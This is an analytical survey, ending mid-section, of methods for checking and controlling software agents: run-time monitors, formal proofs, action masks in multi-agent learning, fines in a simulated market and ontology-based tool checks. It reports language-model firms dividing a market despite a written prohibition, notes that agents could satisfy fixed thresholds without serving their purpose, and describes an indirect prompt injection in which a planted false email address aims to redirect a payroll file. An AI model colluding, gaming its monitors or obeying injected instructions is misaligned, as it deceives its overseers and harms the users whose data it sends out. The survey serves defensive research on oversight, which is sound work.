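| Method | What it examines | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a log | One finished trajectory | Whether the recorded behaviour satisfied every norm | Whether the log is accurate, and what happens in other runs |
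| Monitoring | One trajectory so far | Whether a violation has already occurred; with a filter, the monitor can also block an action | Obligations that the agent still has time to meet |
| Proof | Every trajectory of a model | That the modelled system never breaks the norm | Whether the real system matches the model |

The time needed to check a log against a formal property grows only polynomially with the log's length, according to *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (2024). A finished log also shows whether obligations were met. For example, a buyer who has not paid by the end of the log has broken the norm. However, checking a finished log cannot prevent the violations it finds.

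A monitor has to evaluate trajectories before they are finished. Suppose Nao takes the battery without paying. Nao has not yet broken the "must" norm, since it could still pay, or the "before" norm, which only a late payment would break. A monitor that checks each norm separately therefore reports nothing. But Nao can no longer satisfy both norms, because paying later would break "before" and never paying would break "must". A monitor that checks the norms together can report the problem as soon as Nao takes the battery.

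### Monitoring messages in a hospital

Engelmann, Panisson and colleagues (2022), in *RV4JaCa*, present a monitor for agents built with JaCaMo, the platform that includes the Moise software. It works in four steps:

1. A component called a sniffer copies every message between the agents.
2. Another component converts each message into a record of its sender, receiver, type and content, and sends this to the monitor.
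3. The monitor compares the record with the messages that the rules allow next.
4. If the message is not among them, the monitor reports a violation, and a separate agent can warn the agents involved.

The case study is a system that helps hospital staff allocate beds. A human operator talks to an assistant agent, which consults other agents to validate or improve a proposed allocation. One rule prevents the operator from changing the subject after the assistant replies with a validation result. The operator must first respond to the result, for example by accepting the allocation, declining it or requesting a better one.

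The other rule requires agents to answer questions before sending messages about anything else. In simplified form, it is

( question(x, y) answer(y, x) )*

where x and y stand for any two agents, and the star means that the pair of messages can repeat any number of times. The rule doesn't name particular agents, so it also applies to agents that join later.

This rule, as written, is too strict for many conversations. If the operator asks the assistant something and the assistant has to question another agent before replying, the second question violates the rule. The monitor's language has a construct for interleaved exchanges, which a designer could use to allow the second question.

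RV4JaCa checks only messages, so an agent that reports "the patient is in bed 12" follows the protocol whether or not anyone has moved the patient. Engelmann and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and plan to extend the tool to the agents' internal states. They report no error rates or delays, so the case study shows that the approach can be built but not how well it works in a hospital.

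### Blocking a robot's requests

*ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) extends a monitor for ROS 2, a widely used software platform for robots, to cover long-running actions such as driving to a place. The monitor can either log events for a later check or prevent violations by holding each request until a separate program has checked it.

They tested it on a simulated robot with wheels and an arm. Different software packages controlled the driving and the arm, and neither knew enough about the other to keep the combination safe. The team wrote three rules in linear temporal logic, a logic for statements about time in which G means "at every moment":

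```
G( drive requested        ⇒  arm stowed or in carrying position )
G( arm movement requested ⇒  not driving )
G( gripper opening requested ⇒  not driving )
```

In one scenario, the robot was carrying a box over five metres when a program asked it to open the gripper. It dropped the box when run without the monitor, but with the monitor the request failed and the robot carried the box to its destination. In the other scenario, the monitor rejected an arm movement in the same way. Neither scenario tested whether the monitor would prevent the robot from driving with its arm out.

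The rules as written also allow the robot to drive while its arm unfolds. If a program requests an arm movement while the robot is standing still, and a drive request arrives before the arm has left its stowed position, the monitor would allow both requests while correctly enforcing all three rules. A further rule against starting to drive during an arm movement would prevent this.

How the monitor blocks a forbidden action depends on whether the action has started. If it has not, the monitor sends a refusal, because the program that made the request would otherwise keep waiting for a reply. Once the robot has started the action, the monitor must request its cancellation, since hiding the robot's progress messages would not stop the robot. Regimentation is therefore limited to actions that the monitor can intercept before they begin, and any later intervention is enforcement.

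The checks also take time. Paltrinieri and Ferrando measured the delay with very short actions that calculated sequences of numbers, and a checking program that approved everything. The median run took 6.5 times as long with the monitor. In the largest test, 400 actions took 8.8 seconds instead of 0.9, or about 20 milliseconds more per action. That delay would matter little for one drive across a room, although a long drive produces more progress messages to check. Paltrinieri and Ferrando conclude that the monitor needs to be faster before anyone uses it for many short actions.

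### Proving properties beforehand

A proof covers behaviour that nobody has observed yet. In model checking, a program explores every state that a model of the system can reach and looks for one that breaks the rule. In theorem proving, a person and a program use logical steps to prove that the model satisfies the rule.

The number of states is a serious obstacle to model checking. A model with 20 yes-or-no variables has up to 2²⁰ states (about a million), and each further variable doubles that maximum. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) cites a model of a domestic robot that needed about 10 gigabytes of memory to check each safety property.

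They also discuss the "reality gap", which is that no model matches the physical world closely enough to guarantee that a result carries over. In one project they review, Mitsch and colleagues proved that a ground robot would not collide with stationary or moving obstacles, with software completing 85% of the proof steps automatically. The team later generated monitors from its model to detect when the world departed from it. Combining the two is sensible because the proof covers every run that fits the model, and the monitor can warn when a run doesn't fit.

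A rough model can still help find faults. In another study that Luckcuck and colleagues cite, a simple simulation reproduced 32 of the 33 bugs from a robot's field test, although reproducing known bugs is easier than showing that there are no others.

Two surveys give an idea of which methods researchers use. Luckcuck and colleagues cover 2007 to 2018, and Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, extend the period to 2024:

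| Approach | Papers to 2018 (63 in total) | Papers to 2024 (181 in total) |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | 32 | 130 |
| Monitoring at run time | 3 | 24 |
| Theorem proving | 3 | 18 |

Azaiez and colleagues warn against comparing the totals directly, because they searched more widely and used different terms. Their own data are better evidence of a trend, and show that the number of papers on run-time monitoring has risen substantially since 2013. About 17% of the papers in their survey combined several formal approaches.

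Only 3 of the 181 papers used an ontology to describe the system, and 3 used one to state the properties to verify, while 90 stated properties in temporal logic. One reason may be that temporal logic has operators for "always" and "eventually", which OWL lacks.

Engineers therefore usually have to translate a rule into a formal language before they can verify it. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) reports that requirements in safety-critical fields are usually written in ordinary or semi-structured language, and that experts have to formalise them for the verification tools. An ontology can define what "room" and "occupied" refer to in both the original rule and its formal version. The expert still has to choose the formula for "must", and a proof or a monitor will use that formula even if it requires less than the rule's author intended, as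 in the game of catch.

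## Experiments on agents that learn their behaviour

After choosing a formula for "must", a designer still has to get the agent to follow the rule. If the agent learns its behaviour, the designer can't simply edit a line of code. The designer can instead tell the agent the rule in words, reward it for following the rule or fine it for breaking it, or use software to limit what the agent can do. Four experiments from 2025 and 2026 tried these options in games, a simulated market, and software that reads documents or sends emails. None used physical robots.

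### Roles as masks and goals as bonuses

Julien Soulé and colleagues applied the roles and missions of MOISE+ to trained teams in *An Organizationally-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Explainability and Control in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their framework, MOISE+MARL, works with multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), in which several agents learn together from a common reward. The designer supplies rules called guides:

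| Guide | What the designer specifies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Role action guide | The actions a role allows, given the agent's history and its latest observation | Other actions become unavailable |
| Role reward guide | A penalty for an action outside the role | The reward falls |
| Goal reward guide | A sequence of observations and actions typical of reaching the goal | The reward rises when the agent's history contains the sequence |

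One of the test environments is the cooking game Overcooked-AI, with the roles of chef, assistant and server. A designer could restrict a server with a finished dish to moving or handing it over, subtract points if the server starts chopping vegetables, and add points when it delivers the dish.

Because the guides use the agent's history, they can also express rules about order, such as "chop before cooking". Listing every relevant history would take too long, so designers can write patterns instead. For example, the pattern

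```
[o1, a1, [o2, a2]<0,2>]<1,*>
```

matches any history in which observation o1 and action a1 occur, followed by at most two repetitions of o2 and a2, and in which this whole sequence occurs at least once. Designers can also write the guides as Python functions. MOISE+MARL has explicit rules but no ontology, since it has no logical axioms and no reasoner.

The role action guide uses an action mask, which removes options before the policy chooses one. A number between 0 and 1, called constraint hardness, determines how often the mask applies. At each step, the software draws a random number. If it is below the hardness, the agent must choose from the role's actions. Otherwise, the agent may choose any action. At hardness 1, the default, the mask always applies. At hardness 0.9, it is off for about one step in ten. If the agent chose a forbidden action on 7% of those steps, its overall violation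 rate would be 0.1 × 7% = 0.7%.

The paper's formula reverses the two cases, so it would switch the mask off completely at hardness 1. The prose description must be the correct one, because the agents trained at hardness 1 committed no violations.

The reward at each step, in simplified form, is

R + Σₘ vₘbₘ / (1 − pₘ + ε) + (1 − h) × penalty

where R is the ordinary reward from the environment, h is the hardness, and the penalty is a negative number or zero. For each mission m, bₘ is the bonus for its goals, and vₘ is 1 during the mission's permitted hours and 0 outside them. The value of pₘ is 1 if the agent must take on the mission and 0 if it may, and ε is a small positive number. With ε = 0.1, a bonus of 5 is worth 50 in an obligatory mission and about 4.5 in an optional one.

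An obligation to take on a mission therefore becomes a permission with a larger bonus. If something else earns a larger reward, the agent can learn to neglect the mission. The mask doesn't solve this problem, because it can force an action only by removing all the alternatives.

### What the masks changed

Soulé and colleagues tested MOISE+MARL in four environments: Predator-Prey, where several predators have to catch prey together; Overcooked-AI; a warehouse where agents deliver goods; and a simulated computer network under attack. They first trained agents without a specification, using four learning algorithms in each environment, and kept the algorithm with the highest reward. They then trained new agents with that algorithm and a full specification at hardness 1. For three of the environments, they also report results for a version with roles but no explicit goals.

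| Environment and algorithm | Violations, without → with specification | Organisational fit, without → with | Reward without specification | Reward with roles only | Reward with roles and goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-Prey, MADDPG | 12.3% → 0% | 0.43 → 0.87 | 200.1 | 208.4 | 245.8 |
| Overcooked-AI, MAPPO | 7.1% → 0% | 0.48 → 0.91 | 348.2 | 348.9 | 391.2 |
| Warehouse, Q-Mix | 7.8% → 0% | 0.50 → 0.90 | 257.4 | 278.6 | 307.1 |
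| Network defence, COMA | 12.2% → 0% | 0.45 → 0.83 | 162.4 | Not reported | 188.9 |

At hardness 1, the mask prevents an agent from choosing a forbidden action, so even an untrained agent acting at random would have a violation rate of zero. The zero rates therefore confirm that the mask works, but they don't show that the agents learned to respect their roles. The team could have tested this by removing the masks after training, but reports no such test.

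The test conditions also favoured the masks. Soulé and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote the specifications to cover every observation, so no agent met a situation that its role did not address. In a real warehouse, a robot might find a spilled pallet that no rule covered. If the mask then allowed every action, it would offer no protection, and if it allowed none, the robot would be stuck. The same limitation affects the robustness scores, which measure performance in difficult scenarios and rose from 0.65–0.71 to 0.80–0.89.

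The experiments provide less evidence about penalties. With hardness 0 in Overcooked-AI, the mask is off and the formula applies the full penalty, but the team reports a violation rate of 7.1%, the same as without a specification. In the warehouse, both rates are 7.8%. Either the penalties had no effect or the team treated "no specification" and "hardness 0" as the same condition. Readers can't tell which from the paper, so it provides no clear comparison between penalising a forbidden action and removing it.

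Organisational fit measures how closely the agents resemble an organisation with roles and goals. A program infers roles from sequences that the agents' histories have in common, and goals from groups of similar observations. It then measures how far the agents' behaviour departs from these roles and goals. A team could therefore score highly by consistently following the wrong roles. The score also tends to rise when masks make agents repeat the same actions. A separate consistency score, which compares the inferred organisation with the one the designer specified, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The consistency score is better evidence that the agents behaved as specified, although the program needed manual tuning for each analysis.

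Soulé and colleagues call the rise in fit from 0.43 to 0.87 a "44% increase", but the score rose by 0.44 and so doubled. They also describe the score of 0.91 in Overcooked-AI as 33% higher than the 0.58 of the version with roles only, but it is 57% higher.

Rewards rose in every environment, but it is unclear how much better the agents played. The software adds its bonuses to the reward before the learning algorithm receives it, and the team doesn't specify whether the reported totals include them. When agents had roles but no goals, and so received no goal bonuses, they kept only 18% of the gain in Predator-Prey, 2% in Overcooked-AI and 43% in the warehouse. The goals may have helped the agents find better strategies, or the totals may simply include the bonuses. A count of dishes served would have settled this for Overcooked-AI.

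The team also concludes that some families of algorithm suit the framework better than others. This is hard to judge from the table because each algorithm appears in only one environment. Q-Mix's less stable results, for example, may be due to the algorithm or to the warehouse environment.

### Telling a rule to a language model

Unlike the agents in Soulé's experiments, a language-model agent can read a rule written in ordinary words. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) compares language-model agents with classic systems that store explicit facts and if-then rules in a knowledge base.

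A classic system offers two services, "tell" and "ask". A user can tell it that rain is forecast and then ask whether to take an umbrella. If the knowledge base contains a rule linking rain to umbrellas, a reasoning program derives the answer "yes", which a developer can trace to the fact and the rule. The fact stays in the knowledge base until somebody removes it.

A language model has no equivalent of "tell". Bădică and colleagues imagine a user telling a model that one of them, Costin Bădică, is the new head of Google. The model can use this fact in the current conversation, for instance to write him a welcome email, but the next user will get the old answer. Developers can retrain the model on new facts, but this is slow and expensive and also changes the model in other ways. They can also store facts outside the model and insert the relevant ones into each prompt.

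Norms differ in the same way. Suppose a warehouse wants its agents to keep crates away from fire exits:

| | Formal rule in a classic system | Sentence in a language model's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| How long it lasts | Until somebody removes it | As long as it is in the prompt |
| What a supervisor can inspect | The rule and each step of its application | The sentence, but not how the model applied it |
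| Case outside the wording | The rule does not apply | The model may extend the rule sensibly, or may not |
| Effect on actions | Depends on the software that uses the conclusion | Depends on the model's response |

A sentence in a prompt is explicit in that anyone can read it, but a supervisor cannot follow how it leads to an action. Bădică and colleagues also point out that natural language is ambiguous, a problem that formal languages for agents were meant to reduce. For example, "away from the exit" could mean 1 metre or 5.

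Formal rules have the opposite weakness. A rule about crates doesn't cover a pallet unless the ontology puts both in a common class, whereas a language model would probably also apply the rule to a pallet that blocks an exit. Bădică and colleagues call classic systems "brittle" for this reason, and say the main obstacle to wider use is having to extract rules from experts by hand. Their paper is a reflection on the field, so it doesn't test how often a model follows a rule in its prompt.

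### Fines in a simulated market

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested a rule that the agents had a reason to break. Two language-model agents ran competing firms that made the same two products. In every round, each agent decided how much of each product to make, and the price fell as total output rose. The agents could not send each other messages, but they saw past prices, quantities and profits.

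In an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues, language models in such a market had divided it between them, with each firm making almost all of one product. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues wanted to prevent this, and compared three conditions:

- **Ungoverned:** the agents try to maximise profit and have no rule against dividing the market.
- **Constitutional:** each prompt contains a fixed text that forbids collusion and market division, without any penalty.
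- **Institutional:** software monitors the market, issues warnings and fines, and can suspend a firm.

The software in the institutional condition follows a "governance graph", a public file that lists the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them:

```
Active -> Warning -> Fined -> Suspended
```

A firm can return to Active when a penalty expires or when its behaviour improves. The designers write each norm with fixed fields for who it applies to, whether it obliges, permits or prohibits an action, what that action is, when the norm applies, and what happens after a violation. For example, one norm requires firms to choose their quantities independently, and an Active firm receives a warning if the monitor detects evidence of collusion. The graph, which resembles a flow chart of a disciplinary procedure, is not an ontology because it has no axioms from which a reasoner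 could derive new facts about firms or markets.

The monitor compares measurements such as market concentration with fixed thresholds and makes no use of a language model. Fines take 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round, depending on its record, with a minimum of 200 dollars. The designers want these penalties to satisfy

pS ≥ Δπ

where p is the probability that the system detects and penalises collusion, S is the expected cost of the penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. This is the same reasoning as in the example of a robot that blocks a fire exit when the expected fine is small enough.

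The team used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each playing against itself and against the other two. Each condition had 90 runs, 15 for each of the six pairings. A "collusion tier" from 0 to 4 summarised how far the market had become divided.

| Outcome | Ungoverned | Constitutional | Institutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
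| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written prohibition made almost no difference on average, but its effect depended on the model. It lowered the mean tier from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast played itself, but the mean tier rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when GPT-5 Mini played itself. The fines lowered the tier in all six pairings, which is strong evidence that they changed how the firms divided production.

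The firms did not comply throughout. The software issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and penalised at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs. Such violations are normal under enforcement, as opposed to regimentation. Suspension, the only penalty that directly blocks production, can temporarily worsen the measured problem because it leaves the other firm with the whole market.

The study cannot separate the effect of the fines from the effect of information. Agents in the institutional condition also received a notice every round with their current status, the categories under observation and advice on how to recover, and no condition had notices without fines. The models were not retrained between rounds, so a fine could influence an agent only through what it read about penalties and profits in its prompt.

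The other limitation is that the monitor imposes fines using the same measures that determine the tier. These are the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration (the sum of the firms' squared market shares) and a firm's specialisation (the spread of its output across the two products divided by the average). An agent that reduces both measures avoids fines and improves its score, whether or not buyers benefit. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to satisfy fixed thresholds without serving the purpose of those thresholds.

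The measures can depart far from what buyers care about, as a calculation shows. In Lin's version of the market, the price of a product is 100 − Q/2, where Q is the two firms' combined output of that product. Each firm can make one product for 40 per unit and the other for 50. In the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use as the competitive baseline, neither firm can gain by changing its output alone. Each produces about 46.7 units of the product that is cheaper for it to make and 26.7 of the other. In the divided markets that Lin's team observed, these quantities often settled at about 80 and 5.

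| | Cournot–Nash | Divided market |
|---|---|---|
| Total output of each product | 73.3 | 85 |
| Price | 63.3 | 57.5 |
| Profit per firm per round | 1,444 | 1,438 |
| Concentration | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Specialisation | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Collusion tier | 0 | 4 |

The divided market falls into the most severe tier, although its prices are lower than in the competitive baseline and its firms earn slightly less. Firms that colluded successfully would limit each product to 60 units, made only by the producer with lower costs, and charge 70.

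The study's profit figures support the same conclusion. The average ungoverned run earned as much as 27.6 rounds of the Cournot–Nash equilibrium would have. The agents could see up to 30 past rounds, which suggests that runs lasted at least that long. If they did, the ungoverned firms earned less than they would have in equilibrium. The experiment is therefore good evidence that fines can change a measured pattern of behaviour when a written prohibition does not, but weaker evidence that the fines prevented harm.

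### Building an ontology into an agent's tools

In *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents*, Zhou, Butler and colleagues (2026) used full ontologies to make forbidden actions unavailable to an agent, instead of fining it for taking them. Their agent reads chemistry papers and records how researchers made metal–organic polyhedra, which are cage-like structures of metal clusters joined by organic molecules. The records must conform to existing ontologies of synthesis procedures, chemical species, polyhedra and units of measurement.

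A common approach is to let a language model write a record and validate it afterwards. Zhou and colleagues instead have another language model turn the ontology into a set of tools before the work begins. The agent can add to the database only by calling these tools:

1. A language model reads the ontology and writes a program with functions such as one for recording a temperature.
2. Other software offers these functions to the agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP).
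3. The agent reads a paper and calls a function with the values it has found.
4. The function checks the values and either adds them to the database or returns an error message.

One example uses a paper in which a mixture was "heated at 120 C". The agent submits the value 120 with the unit "C". The ontology allows only "degree Celsius" and "kelvin", so the function rejects "C" and returns the two allowed units. The agent then submits "degree Celsius", and the function accepts the record.

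The program takes its strict checks from the ontology's axioms, including the types of value a relation may have and how many. It also gives the agent the ontology's plain-language comments as guidance, for example on what counts as a separate synthesis step. An OWL reasoner ignores such comments, as the German shepherd example showed, but a language model can use them. However, a language model also writes the program that carries out the checks, and it may misread an axiom. Zhou and colleagues test only the finished records and have no proof that the program preserves the meaning of the axioms, whereas Sirin and colleagues proved that their translation of service descriptions for a planner preserved the meaning.

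The agent's records from 30 papers were compared with 6,705 hand-annotated items. Precision is the share of the agent's entries that were correct, recall is the share of the annotated items that the agent found, and F1 combines the two.

| Type of information | Annotated items | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 without checks and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis steps | 4,940 | 0.831 | 0.855 | 0.843 | 0.572 |
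| Measurements of the product | 926 | 0.868 | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.788 |
| Chemicals | 675 | 1.000 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| Building units | 164 | 0.762 | 0.780 | 0.771 | 0.768 |

Most of the benefit was in the synthesis steps. Without checks and feedback, the agent left out required details, numbered steps inconsistently, and split the procedure into too many parts. Results for the other types of information hardly changed. The team switched off the checks and the error messages together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The team also didn't test the common approach of validating a finished record, so the experiment doesn't show that checking during the work is better than checking afterwards.

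The tools could not ensure that the entries were accurate or complete. About 17% of the entries for synthesis steps passed the checks but did not match the annotations. A function can reject "C" as a unit, but it will accept 150 degrees Celsius when the paper gives 120. The agent also missed 282 of the 675 chemicals, which the checks allowed because an incomplete list can still satisfy the ontology. Every chemical it did record was correct.

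Writing the tools and prompts cost $5.70 in model fees, and processing each paper cost about $3.35. Zhou and colleagues hope that developers can regenerate the tools cheaply whenever an ontology changes, but they have not yet tested this. They have also tried the system only on this one kind of chemistry.

### Blocking actions that an attacker wants

The agent in the chemistry experiment had no reason to resist the rules, but an agent that handles email may have been misled by an attacker. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in a document or web page, and the agent follows it as if it came from the user. *SecureGARD* (Xiong, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence built on an OWL 2 ontology.

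SecureGARD first translates each tool call into a general type of action, so that two email programs with different commands come under the same rules. The ontology connects types of action to types of state through four relations:

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| requires | The state must hold before the action | Sending an email requires a verified recipient |
| establishes | The action makes the state true | Creating a file establishes that it exists |
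| invalidates | The action makes the state false | Deleting the file invalidates this |
| observes | The action can reveal whether the state holds | Looking up a contact can verify the recipient |

During a task, the system also keeps a list of verified facts. Claims by the language model cannot add to this list, and neither can free text from documents. If Req(x) is the set of states that action x requires and V is the set of verified states, the missing requirements are

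M = Req(x) \ V

The action is "forbidden" if it exceeds what the user has authorised. An authorised action is "waiting" if M is not empty, and "ready" otherwise. An unverified state counts as missing, a closed-world rule like the one in the comparison of kitchen robots. The rule is cautious here because a gap in the facts delays the action.

Xiong and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to send a payroll file to Dora. An attacker emails a false address for her and claims that it has been verified. The system does not treat this claim as a verified fact, so the agent cannot send the file yet. The agent then finds a different address for Dora in the contacts, and the system forbids it to send the file to the attacker.

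The ontology started with few rules, including a fixed one against changing anything without a basis in the user's request. Xiong and colleagues extended it using training tasks from AgentDojo, a set of tests for agents that use email, banking and travel tools. A language model proposed new axioms from repeated failures, and software accepted only those that had enough independent evidence, preserved certain existing conclusions and passed further tests. A reasoner also checked that the ontology remained consistent. The process added 24 axioms, and the team then froze the ontology.

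The team tested it on other AgentDojo tasks and two further collections, Agent Security Bench (ASB) and AgentDyn. In this table, each cell gives the result with no defence, with an earlier defence called DRIFT, and with SecureGARD:

| Model | Tests | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | AgentDojo | 27.3% / 2.3% / 0% | 67.4% / 57.3% / 58.8% |
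| GPT-4o-mini | ASB | 49.1% / 4.7% / 0% | 51.7% / 26.5% / 34.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | AgentDyn | 50.0% / 3.1% / 0% | 46.7% / 18.3% / 20.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | AgentDojo | 2.8% / 0.4% / 0% | 87.3% / 65.7% / 61.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | ASB | 10.5% / 2.3% / 0% | 23.7% / 29.3% / 35.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | AgentDyn | 2.2% / 0% / 0% | 73.3% / 11.7% / 26.7% |

No attack succeeded against SecureGARD in any of these tests, and it usually completed more tasks than DRIFT. But with Qwen3.8-Flash on AgentDyn, it lowered the share of attacks that succeeded from 2.2% to zero while lowering the share of ordinary tasks completed from 73.3% to 26.7%. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on the agent's use, and a bank might accept it more readily than someone booking restaurants.

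The ontology's share of this protection is less clear. SecureGARD also removes suspicious content from documents and tool results before the language model sees them. In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, this step changed something in 421 of 477 attacked runs. The agent proposed an action that matched the attacker's aim in only 38 runs. The checks on actions stopped or delayed such an action in 13 runs, and the agent carried one out in 26, though none of these achieved the attacker's full objective. The two groups overlap because some runs contained several proposals.

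Removing the ontology's reasoning about states raised the attack success rate in these tests from 0% to 0.21%, or one run in 477. Removing the rule that changes must be based on the user's request raised it to 1.7%. The team did not report results without document processing, which probably prevented most attacks before any rule applied. The evidence for the axioms is stronger on ASB, where 4.3% of attacks succeeded with the initial ontology and none did after the team added the 24 axioms from AgentDojo. This suggests that rules learned from one set of tools can protect an agent that uses others.

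The attacks came from the standard test collections and were not designed specifically to defeat SecureGARD. An attacker who knew the system might try to corrupt the contact list, since the ontology treats a successful lookup as evidence. Xiong and colleagues note that zero observed attacks are not a guarantee, and that their four relations cannot yet express more complex conditions, including many that involve time.

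### Told, rewarded or imposed

The experiments combine these ways of conveying a rule:

| Experiment | Form of the rules | Told to the agent | Rewarded or fined | Imposed on its actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOISE+MARL | Roles and goals, without an ontology | No | Bonuses for goals, penalties for leaving a role | Masks |
| Governance graph | States and structured norms, without an ontology | Prohibition in one condition, notices in another | Fines | Suspensions |
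| Ontology-to-tools | Several ontologies | Instructions and error messages | No | Tools that reject invalid entries |
| SecureGARD | OWL 2 ontology | Missing requirements | No | Checks that block or delay actions |

Only the market experiment compares telling agents the rules with another method on the same task, and fines worked much better than telling. No experiment cleanly compares rewarding with imposing. MOISE+MARL could have made this comparison by training one team with penalties and another with masks, but its results at hardness 0 are too unclear. "Reward" also means different things in these experiments. In MOISE+MARL, a bonus changes the policy's parameters during training, and the agent may keep the habit afterwards. In the market, a fine changes only the model's input, so its effect could disappear if the notices and market history were removed.

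Imposing a rule is the most dependable way to control the behaviour it covers, and it works even if the agent does not understand the rule or have any reason to follow it. The remaining failures occur when no role covers an observation, when a temperature is wrong but its unit is permitted, or when an action seems to have a basis in the user's request. A designer who imposes rules therefore has to put more effort into writing them, while one who relies on a prompt can leave some cases to the model's judgement but must accept that it will sometimes ignore the rule.

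Rules also work better when the agent learns why its action failed. Jensen's agents in Bomberman received refusals without a usable reason and could not tell what to do next. Zhou's tools list the values they accept, and SecureGARD names the missing requirement so that the agent can try to meet it. When Xiong and colleagues removed this chance to retry, the agent completed 8.3 percentage points fewer tasks without an attack and 9.8 points fewer under attack. The attacks failed even without the retry.

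## Do explicit goals make agents easier to check and control?

Software that blocked forbidden actions controlled agents well in the experiments, while a written prohibition achieved almost nothing on average in the simulated market. Both results bear on a broader claim, that explicit, machine-readable goals make agents easier to check and to control. Checking means finding out whether an agent's behaviour satisfies a specification. Control means getting the agent to behave that way. The claim rests on six premises:

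1. The specification means the same to its authors and to the machine.
2. It captures what people want.
3. Its terms refer to the right things in the world.
4. A machine can decide in time whether the agent complies.
5. The agent's behaviour depends on the specification.
6. The specification stays valid as the world and the agent's concepts change.

Suppose a warehouse has a norm that robots must not leave a crate within 1 m of a fire exit. Each premise can fail separately:

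| Failed premise | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Same meaning | The authors think "crate" covers pallets, but the axioms don't | The check passes an exit with a pallet in front of it |
| 2. What people want | A stretcher needs 2 m of clear floor | The check passes an exit that a stretcher can't reach |
| 3. Right reference | The map shows the exit in the wrong place | The check measures distances from a blank wall |
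| 4. Decision in time | The verdict takes an hour | The exit stays blocked during a fire |
| 5. Dependence | The robot's training favoured fast deliveries over clear exits | The check correctly reports a blocked exit |
| 6. Continued validity | Builders add another exit | The check ignores the new exit |

Checking requires premises 1 to 4 and 6. It doesn't require premise 5, because if only that premise fails, the supervisor still gets a correct and timely verdict that the robot broke the rule. Control requires premise 5 as well, but premise 5 alone isn't enough, because a robot that perfectly follows a mistaken rule keeps the wrong piece of floor clear. A trained robot might also follow a rule that no machine can check in time, but its operator would have no way of knowing that it did.

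### Reading a formula

People who write a specification read the names in it, but a reasoner uses only the logic, so a formula can look right and still permit something they never considered. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well people notice this. They gave 62 people, some of whom knew formal methods, sets of constraints in signal temporal logic, a language for statements about how quantities change over time. Participants judged whether the constraints would keep an agent playing capture the flag on a grid out of harm and let it complete its task.

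Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. They also tended to approve whatever they saw, which raised their accuracy on valid specifications and lowered it on invalid ones. This bias is worse than the opposite one, because reviews are meant to catch invalid specifications. The result comes from one game and one logic, and OWL axioms about kinds of things may be easier to read than formulas about time. But the result is direct evidence against assuming that people understand a specification because it is formal.

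A reviewer doesn't have to read the formula, though. A program can generate short trajectories that the formula allows and show them as stories or animations. For the shop's "before" norm, it might show a customer who takes a battery and never pays. For the game of catch, it might show a runner who visits only one letter. A person can see what is wrong with either without knowing logic.

This makes premise 1 more plausible, but the program must pick revealing examples from an enormous number of allowed ones. Siu and colleagues recommend better presentation and training, and want researchers to test these improvements before claiming that formal specifications are easy to interpret.

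### Open texture

People who understand every consequence of the formula they wrote may still not have settled what they want. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard example in a 1958 essay, a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. General terms have clear cases, but they also have cases that their meaning does not decide. Hart called this "open texture" in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Rule-makers cannot remove the problem by thinking harder, because they cannot foresee every combination of facts.

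An ontology seems to offer a cure, since an author can define the term:

Vehicle ≡ Device ⊓ ∃hasPart.Motor

A reasoner that knows an object's parts can now decide many of the doubtful cases, but it gets some of them wrong. It classifies an electric wheelchair as a vehicle and bans it. It lets a horse-drawn carriage enter if the ontology also states that the carriage has no motor.

It would be better to state only the clear cases:

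```
Car  ⊑ Vehicle
Pram ⊑ ¬Vehicle
```

Under the open-world assumption, the ontology implies neither that an electric scooter is a vehicle nor that it isn't one. A program at the park gate can respond to that gap by calling the park keeper. This resembles Hart's view of the law, in which judges use discretion when the meaning of a rule doesn't settle a case.

However, the gap appears only when the classification is uncertain. Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied to Hart in 1958 with the case of a working army truck that local people want to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any definition, so the program would refuse it without calling anyone. The doubt is about the rule's purpose, which isn't in the axioms.

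The same difficulty affects rules about safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that advocates mathematical guarantees for AI systems, discusses a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about whether some outcomes are harms. An engineer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network.

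### Side effects and permitted actions

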